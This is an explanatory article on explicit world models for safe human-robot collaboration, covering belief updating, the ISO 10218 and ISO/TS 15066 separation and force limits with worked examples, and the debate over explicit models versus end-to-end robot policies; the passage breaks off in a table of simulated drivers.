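# Explicit world models for safe human-robot collaboration

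## What is an explicit world model of a shared workspace?

An explicit world model is a separate part of a robot's software that holds the robot's estimate of its surroundings. Other parts of the software can query it to predict the result of an action. A shared workspace is an area that a person and a moving robot occupy at the same time without a fence between them. A model of this workspace has to represent the objects in it and also where the person's hands are, what the person is doing, and what they are likely to do next.

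Robots have had world models for about half a century. Shakey, a mobile robot of the 1970s, kept a list of logical statements about rooms, doors, objects and itself, and its programs could add, delete, replace or fetch them. *Robotic world models* (Sakagami, Lay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed four decades of such systems and found that the term had come to mean several different things. Older robotics mostly uses it for a store of facts about the present, while machine learning mostly uses it for a predictor. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Wu, Abbeel and colleagues), for example, defines world models as "predictive representations of how environments evolve under actions". A robot working beside a person needs both, because a prediction has to start from some estimate of the present.

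The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, also found no consensus. The team would reserve the term "world model" for systems that keep an internal state, model how it changes and make testable predictions. A program that generates convincing video of a workbench can still fail that standard, for instance by losing track of a part once it goes out of view.

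### An assembly cell with two trays

In a small assembly cell, for example, a person might stand at a bench and build a toy car. The left tray holds connectors, which join tubes into a frame, and the right tray holds axles, which carry wheels. Tubes and wheels lie on a rack behind the bench, out of the person's reach, and a robot arm fetches them one at a time. The arm's shortest path from the rack to the bench passes just above the left tray. The software therefore has to work out from the person's movements which part they will need and whether a hand is about to be in the arm's way.

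This cell is invented, but it closely resembles a real one that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for *Robustifying Long-term Human-Robot Collaboration through an Intent- and Progress-Aware Framework*. There, a person assembles a toy car while an arm delivers tubes, turns the base and lifts the body. A reach for the connectors suggests that the person needs a tube, but whether they need a short or a long one depends on which parts are already in place.

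The cycle starts with sensing. A depth camera above the bench provides images, and sensors in the arm's joints measure their angles. These readings don't capture the full state, which is all the facts that matter for what happens next. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) divides the state into world, human and robot parts, and assumes that the robot observes the human part only through sensor readings that may be noisy or incomplete.

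Because some of the state stays hidden, the software keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, given what the robot has sensed. Suppose the half-built car makes connectors a likelier next step than axles, 60 percent against 40. The camera then picks up the hand drifting left, a movement four times as likely from someone heading for the connectors as from someone heading for the axles. Multiplying 0.6 by four and 0.4 by one gives 2.4 against 0.4, so the belief in "connectors" rises to about 86 percent. The general rule is

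new belief(s) ∝ O(o | s) × Σ T(s | s′, a) × old belief(s′)

The sum over every earlier state s′ carries the old belief forward in time, where T is the probability that s′ turns into s after the robot takes action a. O, the probability of getting the reading o if s were the true state, then corrects the result.

The software then makes a prediction by querying the model with a candidate action, such as carrying a tube along the short path. The model returns an estimate of where the arm, the tube and the person's hand would be. The prediction horizon is how far ahead that estimate reaches. Yu and colleagues forecast five camera frames of upper-body movement from the five most recent frames.

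Motion predictors become much less accurate the further ahead they forecast. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) reports that on a standard set of recorded movements, the average error per joint of a predictor called PhysMoP was 2.1 millimetres at 80 milliseconds ahead and 103.9 millimetres at one second. An error of ten centimetres, roughly the width of a hand, could be enough to confuse two neighbouring trays. The test was favourable to PhysMoP, because the predictor started from motion-capture recordings, which are much cleaner than a robot's own camera estimates, and the error measure leaves out mistakes about where the body as a whole is standing. PhysMoP also ignores the robot's actions, so it can't forecast where a person's hand would go if the robot's arm swung left.

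A planner searches through actions, compares their predicted results and picks a sequence. In the cell, when the belief puts 86 percent on "connectors", a sensible planner fetches a tube and takes the long way round the left tray. It should often take the long way even when the belief points to the right tray because, as Zhang and Cui note, a collision is far worse than a delay. Suppose the detour adds one second and the designers rate a blow to the hand as badly as a thousand seconds of delay. The short path is then worth taking only if the chance of hitting a hand above the left tray is below one in a thousand. A planner that acted on the single most likely goal would take the short path as soon as "connectors" dropped below one half. Zhang and Cui also warn that a planner is an optimiser, so it will exploit the model's errors wherever the model does not indicate uncertainty.

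A policy is a rule that maps what the robot has sensed, or its current belief, to an action. A policy can come from a planner's search or from training on demonstrations, and the two methods combine well. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), for example, describes planners that choose the order of skills while learned policies carry out each grasp. An end-to-end policy maps sensor readings and instructions directly to robot actions, with no separate model to query.

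Then the arm acts, the camera takes new images and the cycle repeats. *SERoCS* (2018) describes one full cycle on a real task. A person was working on the cables inside a desktop computer. The robot inferred that they would need the motherboard next, fetched it and carried it towards its slot. The person was still too close, so a safety controller steered the arm away. The robot inserted the board only after the person had finished and moved back.

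### What the model may contain

For the assembly cell, the contents at one instant might look like this. The values are made up.

| Entry | Current estimate | How sure the robot is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object positions | Connectors in the left tray, axles in the right | Very sure; trays seldom move and the camera sees both |
| Task progress | Three of eight tubes fitted | Fairly sure; fitted parts hide one another |
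| The person's body position | Right hand 30 cm from the left tray, moving | Within a few centimetres, worse when the arm blocks the view |
| The person's goal | Get a connector | 86 percent |
| What the person believes | That the connectors are in the left tray | Unsure; the only evidence is what they have had a chance to see |

Most of the difficulty is in the rows about the person. For body position alone, a widely used body model called SMPL uses 72 rotation values to describe a pose. Goals look simpler because designers usually limit them to a short list. Yu and colleagues allow four: getting connectors, getting screws, getting wheels, and no action.

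The last row matters if, for example, a colleague swaps the trays during the person's break. The person then reaches left out of habit for a connector, and software that infers the goal from the movement wrongly fetches a wheel. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of case in a household. Its software keeps one map of objects for the robot and another for the person. Whenever the robot sees the person, the software estimates which objects were in their line of sight, including along the route they probably walked since the last sighting, and updates only those objects in the person's map. It then compares the two maps to list what the person is wrong about. The method generously assumes that the robot starts with a complete map, that someone tells it when objects enter or leave the house, and that the person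 looks where their torso is facing.

Other designers also model the person's mental state. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) says a humanoid has to infer what a person intends, what they believe and what information they share with the robot. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds norms, such as an unspoken assumption that the arm will not reach across someone who is holding a tool.

The column on sureness matters as much as the estimates. Many symbolic models, which consist of named objects, facts and rules, treat any fact missing from the list as false. Quartey points out that this is convenient for search but does not suit imperfect perception, since failing to detect an object is no evidence that it is absent. In the cell, "no hand above the left tray" and "the camera detects no hand above the left tray" are different facts, because the arm can block the camera. Something similar happened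 in *SERoCS*, where the robot at times lost track of the person when something hid them from view. A model can also become outdated. According to Sakagami and colleagues, SPARK, a world model for robots that work with people, tracks people's heads, hands and shoulders but records no times, and it takes the latest estimate as true until new information arrives, which is a fair assumption for a tray but a poor one for a hand.

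### Two senses of "explicit"

The word "explicit" is not always used in the same sense. In the weak sense, a model is explicit if it is a separate component that the rest of the software can query. Sakagami and colleagues describe such a component as having two kinds of interface, "tell" for putting information in and "ask" for getting it out. A component can fit this description even if people can't understand its contents.

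Neural networks can therefore qualify as explicit world models in the weak sense. One example is DayDreamer, a 2022 system in which a robot learns to predict its surroundings. Its encoder network compresses camera images and joint readings into a latent state, a list of numbers that people cannot read directly. Other networks query that list to choose actions and forecast rewards. DayDreamer can also decode the list into a picture, which makes the state somewhat easier to inspect, but seeing the picture doesn't let a person find the entry for the left tray and correct it.

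In the strict sense, a model is explicit only if people can read its contents and correct them. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows this on a wheelchair-mounted arm. When a user asks why the robot will not do something, the software searches the robot's models for the reason and explains it, for example that the microwave is recorded as closed. The user can answer "But the microwave is open!", and the software overwrites the entry. In tests on 40 episodes, each run three times, the system correctly explained missing objects every time and unmet conditions 79 percent of the time. A vision-language model given the same images but no access to the robot's models did considerably worse.

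Even here, making the model readable took work. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, *ikea_bagganas*, which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of odd names raised the 79 percent to 92 percent. The team has not yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would catch the robot's mistakes. Letting people correct the robot also carries a risk, because a person who is wrong about the microwave can make the robot wrong too.

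A symbolic model is explicit in both senses, provided the names make sense to someone. A latent model is explicit only in the weak sense, and an end-to-end policy is explicit in neither. Some models fall in between. The 72 numbers of an SMPL pose are hard for a person to interpret, but software can draw the body they describe, and anyone can see whether the drawing matches the person.

Published papers use the term more loosely. Kolb and colleagues contrast explicit representations, which have a defined format that other programs can reuse, with latent ones inside an end-to-end system. In their view, latent representations can capture abstract preferences but have little use outside the task they were trained for, while explicit ones serve many tasks but are hard to define and build reliably. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies "explicit" to the physics simulators in which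 engineers train robots, and describes world models as internal representations.

### Safety, reliability and efficiency

Safety means that nobody comes to harm, reliability means that the robot behaves consistently and as people expect, and efficiency means that the work gets done with little wasted time or effort. An arm that never leaves its rack is safe but does no work. One that swings over the left tray at the same speed every time is consistent and may be quick, but it could injure someone whose hand is in the way.

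Engineers who specify a real cell tend to keep these goals separate. *Insights from an Industrial Collaborative Assembly Project* (2022) lists flexibility, safety and productivity as separate requirements, each with its own line of research. The goals can also conflict within seconds. When the safety controller in *SERoCS* pushed the arm back, it kept the person clear but delayed the delivery.

Research papers are less careful, partly because "reliable" can mean almost anything. *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kwok, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as meaningful only relative to the goals and expectations of the people involved, which is reasonable but does not measure injuries. Similarly, Quartey notes that a high rate of completed tasks does not show that the robot kept to every constraint on any particular run. For example, a run can count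 as a success even if the robot brushes someone's wrist while delivering the right tube.

The main results from Yu and colleagues are a 15.9 percent cut in task time, a 91.8 percent success rate and an 84 percent satisfaction score. These are good results for efficiency and, more loosely, for reliability, but none of them measures harm. The study was also too small to provide much evidence about harm. Ten people each did three subtasks four times under six conditions, for a total of 720 runs. Even if nobody was hurt and every run counts as independent, the data could rule out only injury rates above roughly one in 240 runs. At a rate just below that limit, a cell that does a few hundred deliveries a day could still injure someone daily.

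## How are people kept safe around robots without predicting what they will do?

The oldest method is to put a fence between people and the robot. When a task needs both in the same space, engineers commonly use one of two other methods. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it can always halt before a person reaches it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force and pressure below injury limits. Both work the same way whether the person is reaching for a connector or an axle. A predictive model is worth adding only if it makes people safer than these methods do, or speeds up the work without making anyone less safe.

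### Speed and separation monitoring

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a horizontally mounted laser scanner watches two nested fields around the robot. When a person enters the inner, protective field, the robot stops. In the outer, warning field it runs at a fraction of its normal speed:

s(d) = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

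Here d is the smallest measured distance between the person and the robot, d₀ is the edge of the protective field, and d₁ is the edge of the warning field. If the edges lie at one and two metres, the robot slows to half speed when a person is 1.5 metres away.

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to finish stopping before the person arrives. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives a formula for this protective separation distance, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out term by term:

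S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. With a constant speed it is v_h × (T_r + T_s), where T_r is the reaction time and T_s the stopping time.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers during its reaction time, before it starts to brake: v_r × T_r.
- S_s is the robot's stopping distance. Under constant deceleration it is half of v_r × T_s.
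- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far part of a body can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The specification lets designers use the formula to calculate a fixed distance once from worst-case values, or have software recalculate the distance continuously from measured speeds. The fixed distance is based on a person moving at 1.6 m/s.

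C depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives C = 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d now means the curtain's detection capability, roughly the thickness of the thinnest object it reliably detects. A curtain with a 30 mm capability adds 128 mm to allow for how far fingers can slip between the beams before breaking one.

### A worked example

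Suppose the arm in the assembly cell needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the two position uncertainties add up to 0.10 m. The table compares a fast arm with a slow one.

| Term | Arm at 1.0 m/s, stopping in 0.3 s | Arm at 0.25 m/s, stopping in 0.1 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's travel, S_h | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting, S_r | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| Robot's stopping distance, S_s | 0.15 m | 0.0125 m |
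| Uncertainties, Z_d + Z_r | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total before adding C | 0.99 m | about 0.46 m |

With the 30 mm light curtain, the totals become about 1.12 m and 0.59 m.

The person's movement makes up roughly two thirds of the distance in both columns. Cutting the arm's speed to a quarter only halves the distance, and most of that reduction comes from the arm stopping sooner, which gives the person less time to walk. Even an arm that barely moves would need 0.26 m plus C if it takes 0.1 seconds to react.

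The conventional speed for a walking person is 1.6 m/s. ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place protective devices, uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand, which would raise the fast arm's total to 1.15 m. Someone who runs or stumbles towards the arm could exceed both speeds, so "worst case" here means the worst case the standards cover.

The result also depends on an accurate stopping time. If worn brakes or a heavier part lengthened the fast arm's stop from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, it would need 1.41 m, and a field set at 0.99 m would be too small without anyone noticing. Stopping time is even harder to determine for humanoids. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a walking robot's stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride, so designers can only bound the distance using the worst stop they have measured.

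### Power and force limiting

The second method limits the force and pressure of contact between the robot and a person. The standards distinguish transient contact, in which the arm hits a body part that can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm traps the body part, for instance by pressing a hand against the bench. The limits cover 29 regions of the body. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits in the original tables as pain thresholds.

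For transient contact, a force limit translates into a speed limit. Treat the body region as a spring of stiffness k. At the maximum permitted force F_max, the spring has absorbed an energy of F_max²/2k. The energy available in the collision is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed and μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body region: μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h). Setting the two equal gives

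v_max = F_max / √(μk)

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) expresses the limit through the same quantities. With made-up values of 150 N for the force limit, 40,000 N/m for the stiffness and 10 kg for the robot's mass, a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg gives a speed limit of about 1.0 m/s. If the robot would hit a 40 kg torso instead, and the other values stay the same, the limit falls to about 0.27 m/s because the torso is harder to push aside.

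The method doesn't need to track the person, which is a big advantage in a cell where the arm often blocks the camera. But according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, designers typically set one fixed speed, low enough for the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace. If someone could bend down and put their head in the arm's path, the arm has to move slowly all day, even when nobody is near. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that jobs needing higher speeds will often do better with separation monitoring or an ordinary fence.

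### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that build a robot into a working cell. The 2011 edition of Part 2 listed four ways for people and robots to work together: a monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. It gave almost no detail on how to do any of them. *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (ISO/TS 15066) supplied that detail in 2016, but as a separate specification that did not bind integrators the way the standard did.

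ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the new edition of Part 2, incorporates most of the specification's requirements. The separation distance now has its own annex, Annex L, which is normative, so integrators who claim to follow the standard must comply with it. Hartmann and colleagues compared the two documents and report that the specification's formulas moved into this annex and became normative, but they record no change to the terms. The contact limits went into Annex M, which is only informative, although the main text refers integrators to it. Integrators who rely on force limiting must now also measure contact forces and pressures in the finished cell.

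The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. ISO gives the example of an arm that can be harmless while carrying a box of paper tissues but dangerous while carrying a hot metal bolt.

Other changes concern the safety functions and how reliable they must be. The 2011 edition of Part 1 set one reliability grade for the safety-related controls of every robot. The 2025 edition keeps that grade for most robots but relaxes it for a new class of small robots, with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. It also adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, which the worked example depends on. A learned component that takes over a safety function would also have to meet the required grade.

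Anyone designing a cell in Europe now may still face conflicting standards, which national standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw, according to ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), the Slovak printing of the European text. The new Part 2 also refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which ISO has since revised. The 2024 revision has a formula with its own uncertainty term and adds calculations for separation distances that change as people move, according to drivesandcontrols.ca's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*.

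The standard covers workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people present are working adults. It excludes household products and robots that care for people, so it does not cover the home robots and wheelchair-mounted arms described in the previous section.

### What the worst-case assumption costs

The fixed formula treats everyone near the robot as if they were walking straight at it. Most of the time they aren't, so the robot slows or stops when it doesn't need to.

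Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, turn the separation rule around to get the highest speed the robot may have at a given distance d from the person:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − a T_r − v_h

Here a is the robot's braking deceleration, and C is a single minimum distance that also allows for the uncertainties. Their settings are 1.6 m/s for the person's speed, 2.5 m/s² for braking, 0.15 seconds for reaction time and 0.25 m for C. At these settings, the robot may move at about 0.56 m/s when the person is a metre away and must be stationary at 0.49 m. If it were certain that the person would stay still, the same formula would allow 1.6 m/s at one metre and nearly 0.8 m/s at 0.49 m.

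This is a serious problem in the assembly cell, because a person working at the bench is almost always within half a metre of where the arm has to put the tube, so the arm would have to wait until they stepped back. Using the person's measured speed recovers some of the lost time, but someone who is standing still can start to reach while the arm is braking. Without a forecast of the next few tenths of a second, it is clear only afterwards whether a stop was needed.

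Parma and colleagues measured how much the classical rule slows a robot by replaying recorded human movements next to a simulated robot that repeatedly picked up and placed objects. Over 15,000 seconds, the robot using the rule averaged 15 percent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps, about one every six minutes. With a controller that also used the person's measured acceleration, it completed 994, or one every 15 seconds. The better forecast explains only part of the gap, because the second controller could also swerve off its planned path and the first could not.

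Some needless stops happen when no person is present. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that most separation sensors cannot distinguish people from objects, so an automated delivery vehicle passing the cell slows the arm just as a worker would. They propose using thermal cameras to recognise people and allowing shorter distances for everything else. This would save time, but clothing, helmets and goggles weaken the heat signal, and if the camera mistook a worker for a vehicle, the system would apply the shorter distance to that worker.

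### What the separation distance leaves out

The formula assumes that a sensor has detected the person. Z_d allows for an error in the measured position, and C for a short delay in detection, but neither accounts for someone completely hidden behind the arm or a rack. A horizontal laser scanner covers a single plane, so one set at leg height can't detect a hand above the bench. Sensors on the arm avoid some of these blind spots but may have very little range. Himmelsbach and colleagues mention a capacitive skin that detects obstacles at two to five centimetres. A person moving at 1.6 m/s crosses five centimetres in about 0.03 seconds, well before the arm in the worked example would begin to brake.

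The distance also concerns the robot's own motion, but a car body that slips from the gripper keeps moving after the arm has stopped. According to the cross-reference table in the Slovak text, the 2025 edition covers falling and ejected objects in a separate clause on end-effectors, the grippers and tools at the end of the arm. The standard does not cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid.

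Sharp tools mainly undermine force limiting. The standard's advice for making contact safer includes rounding edges, enlarging the contact surface and covering it with soft material, none of which is possible for a knife that has to cut. Even a gentle push produces a hundred times the pressure when a blade concentrates it on a hundredth of the area. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* therefore confines the arm to a region above the cutting board, in addition to limiting its speed and torque.

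Some tasks require contact. Separation monitoring allows a simple handover, since a person may take a tube from an arm that is standing still. It does not allow the person and the arm to carry a frame together, because the arm would have to stop before the person could take hold. The integrator has to use hand guiding or force limiting for that job.

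## Why build an explicit model instead of learning the robot's behaviour directly?

Forecasting the person's next movement could prevent many of the needless stops that the worst-case rule causes in the assembly cell, but the robot may not need a separate model to do this. An end-to-end policy trained on enough recordings of people at benches might learn to slow down near a reaching hand without any component that represents the hand, the tray or the person's goal. An explicit model is therefore worth adding only if it does something that end-to-end training doesn't.

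### The argument from ambiguity

Kwok and colleagues argue for explicit models on the grounds that people are hard to understand. Their paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own.

Instructions to a robot can be ambiguous. Suppose the person in the cell says "give me the other one" and nods towards the rack. The words could refer to any part on it. A human colleague would work out the meaning from the nod, the short tube the person has just put down, and the gap in the frame. Since the meaning depends on all of this, nobody can specify the correct delivery in advance, and whether the robot is reliable depends on what this person meant and expected.

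Kwok and colleagues argue that end-to-end learning makes reliability depend entirely on learning verifiably correct models for every task and situation, which may not be possible when the right answer changes during the conversation. They conclude that the robot and the person should build a shared understanding, or common ground, as they work, and that the robot should keep it in an explicit world model that it updates continually. The robot would then commit to an interpretation, for example that "the other one" means the long tube.

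This aim differs from that of formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification. They might prove that the arm never exceeds a certain speed near a hand, but they can't prove that it fetches the right tube unless a specification defines which tube is right.

The premise about ambiguity has good support. In earlier work, members of the same team found that interpreting pointing gestures better made spoken instructions much less ambiguous, and that a person's gaze helped to predict which object they meant. However, an end-to-end policy's camera can also capture gestures and gaze, so these results support using more than the words but don't show that the interpretation should be stored in a separate model.

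A better reason is that people can correct a stored interpretation. If the software has recorded "long tube", it can display those words, and the person can object before the arm moves. With an end-to-end policy, the person may see no sign of a misunderstanding until the arm starts moving towards the wrong part. Kwok and colleagues hint at this when they ask for an "accessible" model, though they don't test whether people would notice and fix errors.

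They also concede that most symbolic models depend heavily on handcrafting and can't scale to the complexity of the real world. One of their own systems, which combined deep learning for perception with symbolic reasoning, did well on a benchmark of questions about collaborative tasks but was fragile in new scenes. They propose having neural networks build and revise the symbols. In NeSyC, for instance, a large language model suggests general rules from the robot's experience and a logic solver checks them. The resulting model would have to be light enough to update in real time but rich enough to capture a social interaction, and they leave open how to achieve both.

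### The case for learning the behaviour directly

An explicit model can only contain what its designers thought to put in it. Yu and colleagues allow a short list of goals, which doesn't include steadying the left tray, wiping up a spill or passing a connector to a colleague. If a person reaches for the left tray for one of these reasons, the software may well classify the movement as "getting connectors". Updating the probabilities carefully wouldn't help, because they have to add up to 100 percent over the goals on the list.

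Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) write in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* that when a robot learns a policy directly, it learns only what it needs to know about the world. If a shift in someone's weight reliably comes before a reach, training can make the policy respond to it even though no engineer defined it as a variable. But in a system with a separate model and planner, the planner receives only the information the model keeps, and mistakes in the model carry over into the plan.

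Adding a task to a symbolic model usually requires an engineer to write new names and rules, while a learned policy needs more examples, and examples from one robot can help another. The strongest evidence for this comes from robot foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tasks and often on several kinds of robot. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into motor commands.

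Physical Intelligence, an American company, released a robot model called π0.7 in April 2026. Clumsy demonstrations can normally teach a robot to be clumsy, so the company labels each recording with information such as its speed and quality. This lets the model learn from poor attempts and still aim for good ones. The Decoder's *physical intelligence shows robot model with llm like generalization flaws included* reports that π0.7 matched the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also folded T-shirts with an 80 percent success rate on an industrial two-armed robot for which the company had collected no folding data.

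Google DeepMind's models have improved quickly too. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a version of the model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, compares the results of its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, with an earlier baseline on individual tasks. The success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. A symbolic model of a dustpan, a brush and loose rubbish would be laborious to write, and it would be of no use for the toolbox.

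These results show impressive breadth and dexterity, but they give little evidence of how a policy behaves when a person gets in the way. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time will still make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Most of those would be dropped tubes and missed grasps, but some could be movements towards a person.

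More data should reduce both kinds of mistake, but data on dangerous moments is much harder to get than data on harmless failures like dropped shirts. A company can't let a robot arm hit ten thousand wrists to find out which approaches go wrong.

### What the leading systems do in practice

Developers have added separate components to the foundation models of 2026 for planning, keeping track of a task and predicting its results. These models are therefore less purely end-to-end than participants in the debate suggest.

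Google DeepMind pairs its policy with a second network, Gemini Robotics ER 2, for what the company calls embodied reasoning. ER 2 monitors the room, plans the steps, passes each one to the policy and tracks progress until the task is done. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers can connect it to any policy or navigation program by declaring that program as a tool. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 used the same division of labour to pick metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports a 96 percent success rate, with an ER model tracking the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind did not say how many attempts this covered or how long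 each took.

ER 2 comes fairly close to an explicit world model in the weak sense, since other software can query it about how far a task has got or whether the task is possible. Its estimates are still rough. Hansen and Xu report a test in which it sorted video frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent complete, and chose the right band 57.4 percent of the time. In another test, it located the frame in which a key event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That may be accurate enough to decide when to start the next step, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about a metre and a half in that time.

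The separate reasoner also has a safety role. Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. This resembles the monitored stop in the industrial standard but lacks its guarantees. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

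π0.7 uses a learned world model for a different purpose. Its policy can take a picture of the goal as part of its instructions, showing what the scene should look like at the end of the current step. While the robot is working, a second, smaller network generates these pictures. In the assembly cell it might draw the bench with the tube in place, and the policy would then try to make the real bench match. But the picture shows where the robot should end up. It doesn't forecast what would happen to the person's hand along each possible path, so a planner couldn't use it to choose the safer one.

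*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Google model, combined the two approaches to teach Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to put drinks cans in a pedal bin. Argon first built a simulated copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It used the copy to practise balancing on three legs and pressing the pedal before having Spot step on the real pedal.

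This demonstration weakens the complaint that explicit models take too much handcrafting, because no engineer built its model. The model is also explicit in the strict sense, since a person who knows the simulator can read and correct the simulated pedal's dimensions. However, the demonstration doesn't provide a model of people. A pedal bin stays where it is and obeys physics that MuJoCo already contains, but no simulator contains equivalent rules for how a worker will react when an arm approaches. A robot has to get those rules from assumptions, data or both.

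### A direct comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested how much built-in assumptions about how people behave help a robot learn. They compared robots that learned with a model of the other person, with and without those assumptions, and a robot that learned its behaviour directly. The test used a simulated road, but the problem is similar at a workbench, where the robot also has to predict how someone will respond to its own movements.

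The robot's car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot needs to move left. A simulated human driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot can wait for the human to pass and merge behind, or merge in front, which is quicker but works only if the human makes room.

Two of the approaches use a model to choose the robot's plan u_R:

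u_R* = argmax R_R(u_R, û_H(u_R))

R_R is the total reward the robot expects over the next few steps, for example for making progress without a collision. The term û_H(u_R) is the model's prediction of what the human will do if the robot follows plan u_R. The two approaches differ in where that prediction comes from.

- **Theory of mind.** The robot assumes that the human is also maximising a reward, r_H = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …, in which each φ measures something drivers care about, such as distance from other cars or progress along the road. The robot learns only the weights θ, by finding values that explain how the human has driven. It then predicts that the human will choose the plan with the highest reward.
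- **Black box.** A neural network learns to predict the human's plan from recent movements and the robot's own plan. It has no built-in idea that drivers want anything.
- **Model-free.** The robot doesn't predict the human at all. It learns a policy by trial and error, using a standard algorithm called PPO.

Both kinds of model were first trained on recordings of the human driving alone. The theory-of-mind robot could merge in front of the human from the start. Its reward formula already included drivers' preference for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the human would slow down to make room. The black box had no examples of the human reacting to another car, so it predicted much the same driving whatever the robot did, and the robot waited.

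More data didn't necessarily fix this. Swamy and colleagues first trained the black-box model on recordings in which the robot drove at a constant speed near the human, but it didn't improve. They then let the robot collect its own data with its current model, retrain and try again. This also failed, because the model predicted that merging in front wouldn't work, so the robot never tried it and never recorded a human making room. The same problem can arise well beyond driving.

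The black-box model matched the theory-of-mind model only when Swamy and colleagues gave it data from the ideal policy, which a real robot wouldn't have. Even then, it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free policy needed several orders of magnitude more data than these models and still performed far worse.

That last gap is so large partly because of the experiment's set-up. The planners were given a model of how cars move, while the model-free policy had to learn this. The simulated human responds to the robot's future plan, which a model-free policy doesn't have, so the researchers had to supply a substitute. They also used PPO with its default settings and acknowledge that more data-efficient algorithms exist. Policies in 2026 also rarely start untrained. π0.7 and Gemini Robotics have already had a great deal of training before they are applied to a new task, so the result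 doesn't show that they need thousands of times more data than a planner with a model.

The black-box result is harder to dismiss. Like the theory-of-mind model, the black box was a separate model that a planner could query, but that separation alone gained the robot very little. The theory-of-mind model's advantage came from correctly assuming that people try not to crash. This gives some support to Kwok and colleagues, who want robots to commit to an interpretation of what people intend. But it doesn't support explicit models in general, and it doesn't show whether the model should be readable.

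### When the assumptions about the person are wrong

In the first experiment, the theory-of-mind robot had an unfair advantage because the simulated human matched its model of people. The human maximised a reward of exactly the form used in the model and could see the robot's plan. Real people are not like this, so Swamy and colleagues built eight altered versions of the simulated driver.

| Simulated driver | What differs from the robot's assumptions |
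| --- | --- |
| Obstructed-View | Can't see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane-Prediction | Swerves away as soon as the robot turns slightly towards its lane |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Nonisotropic-Distance | Minds a car in its own lane more than a car alongside |
| Bounded-Controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning |
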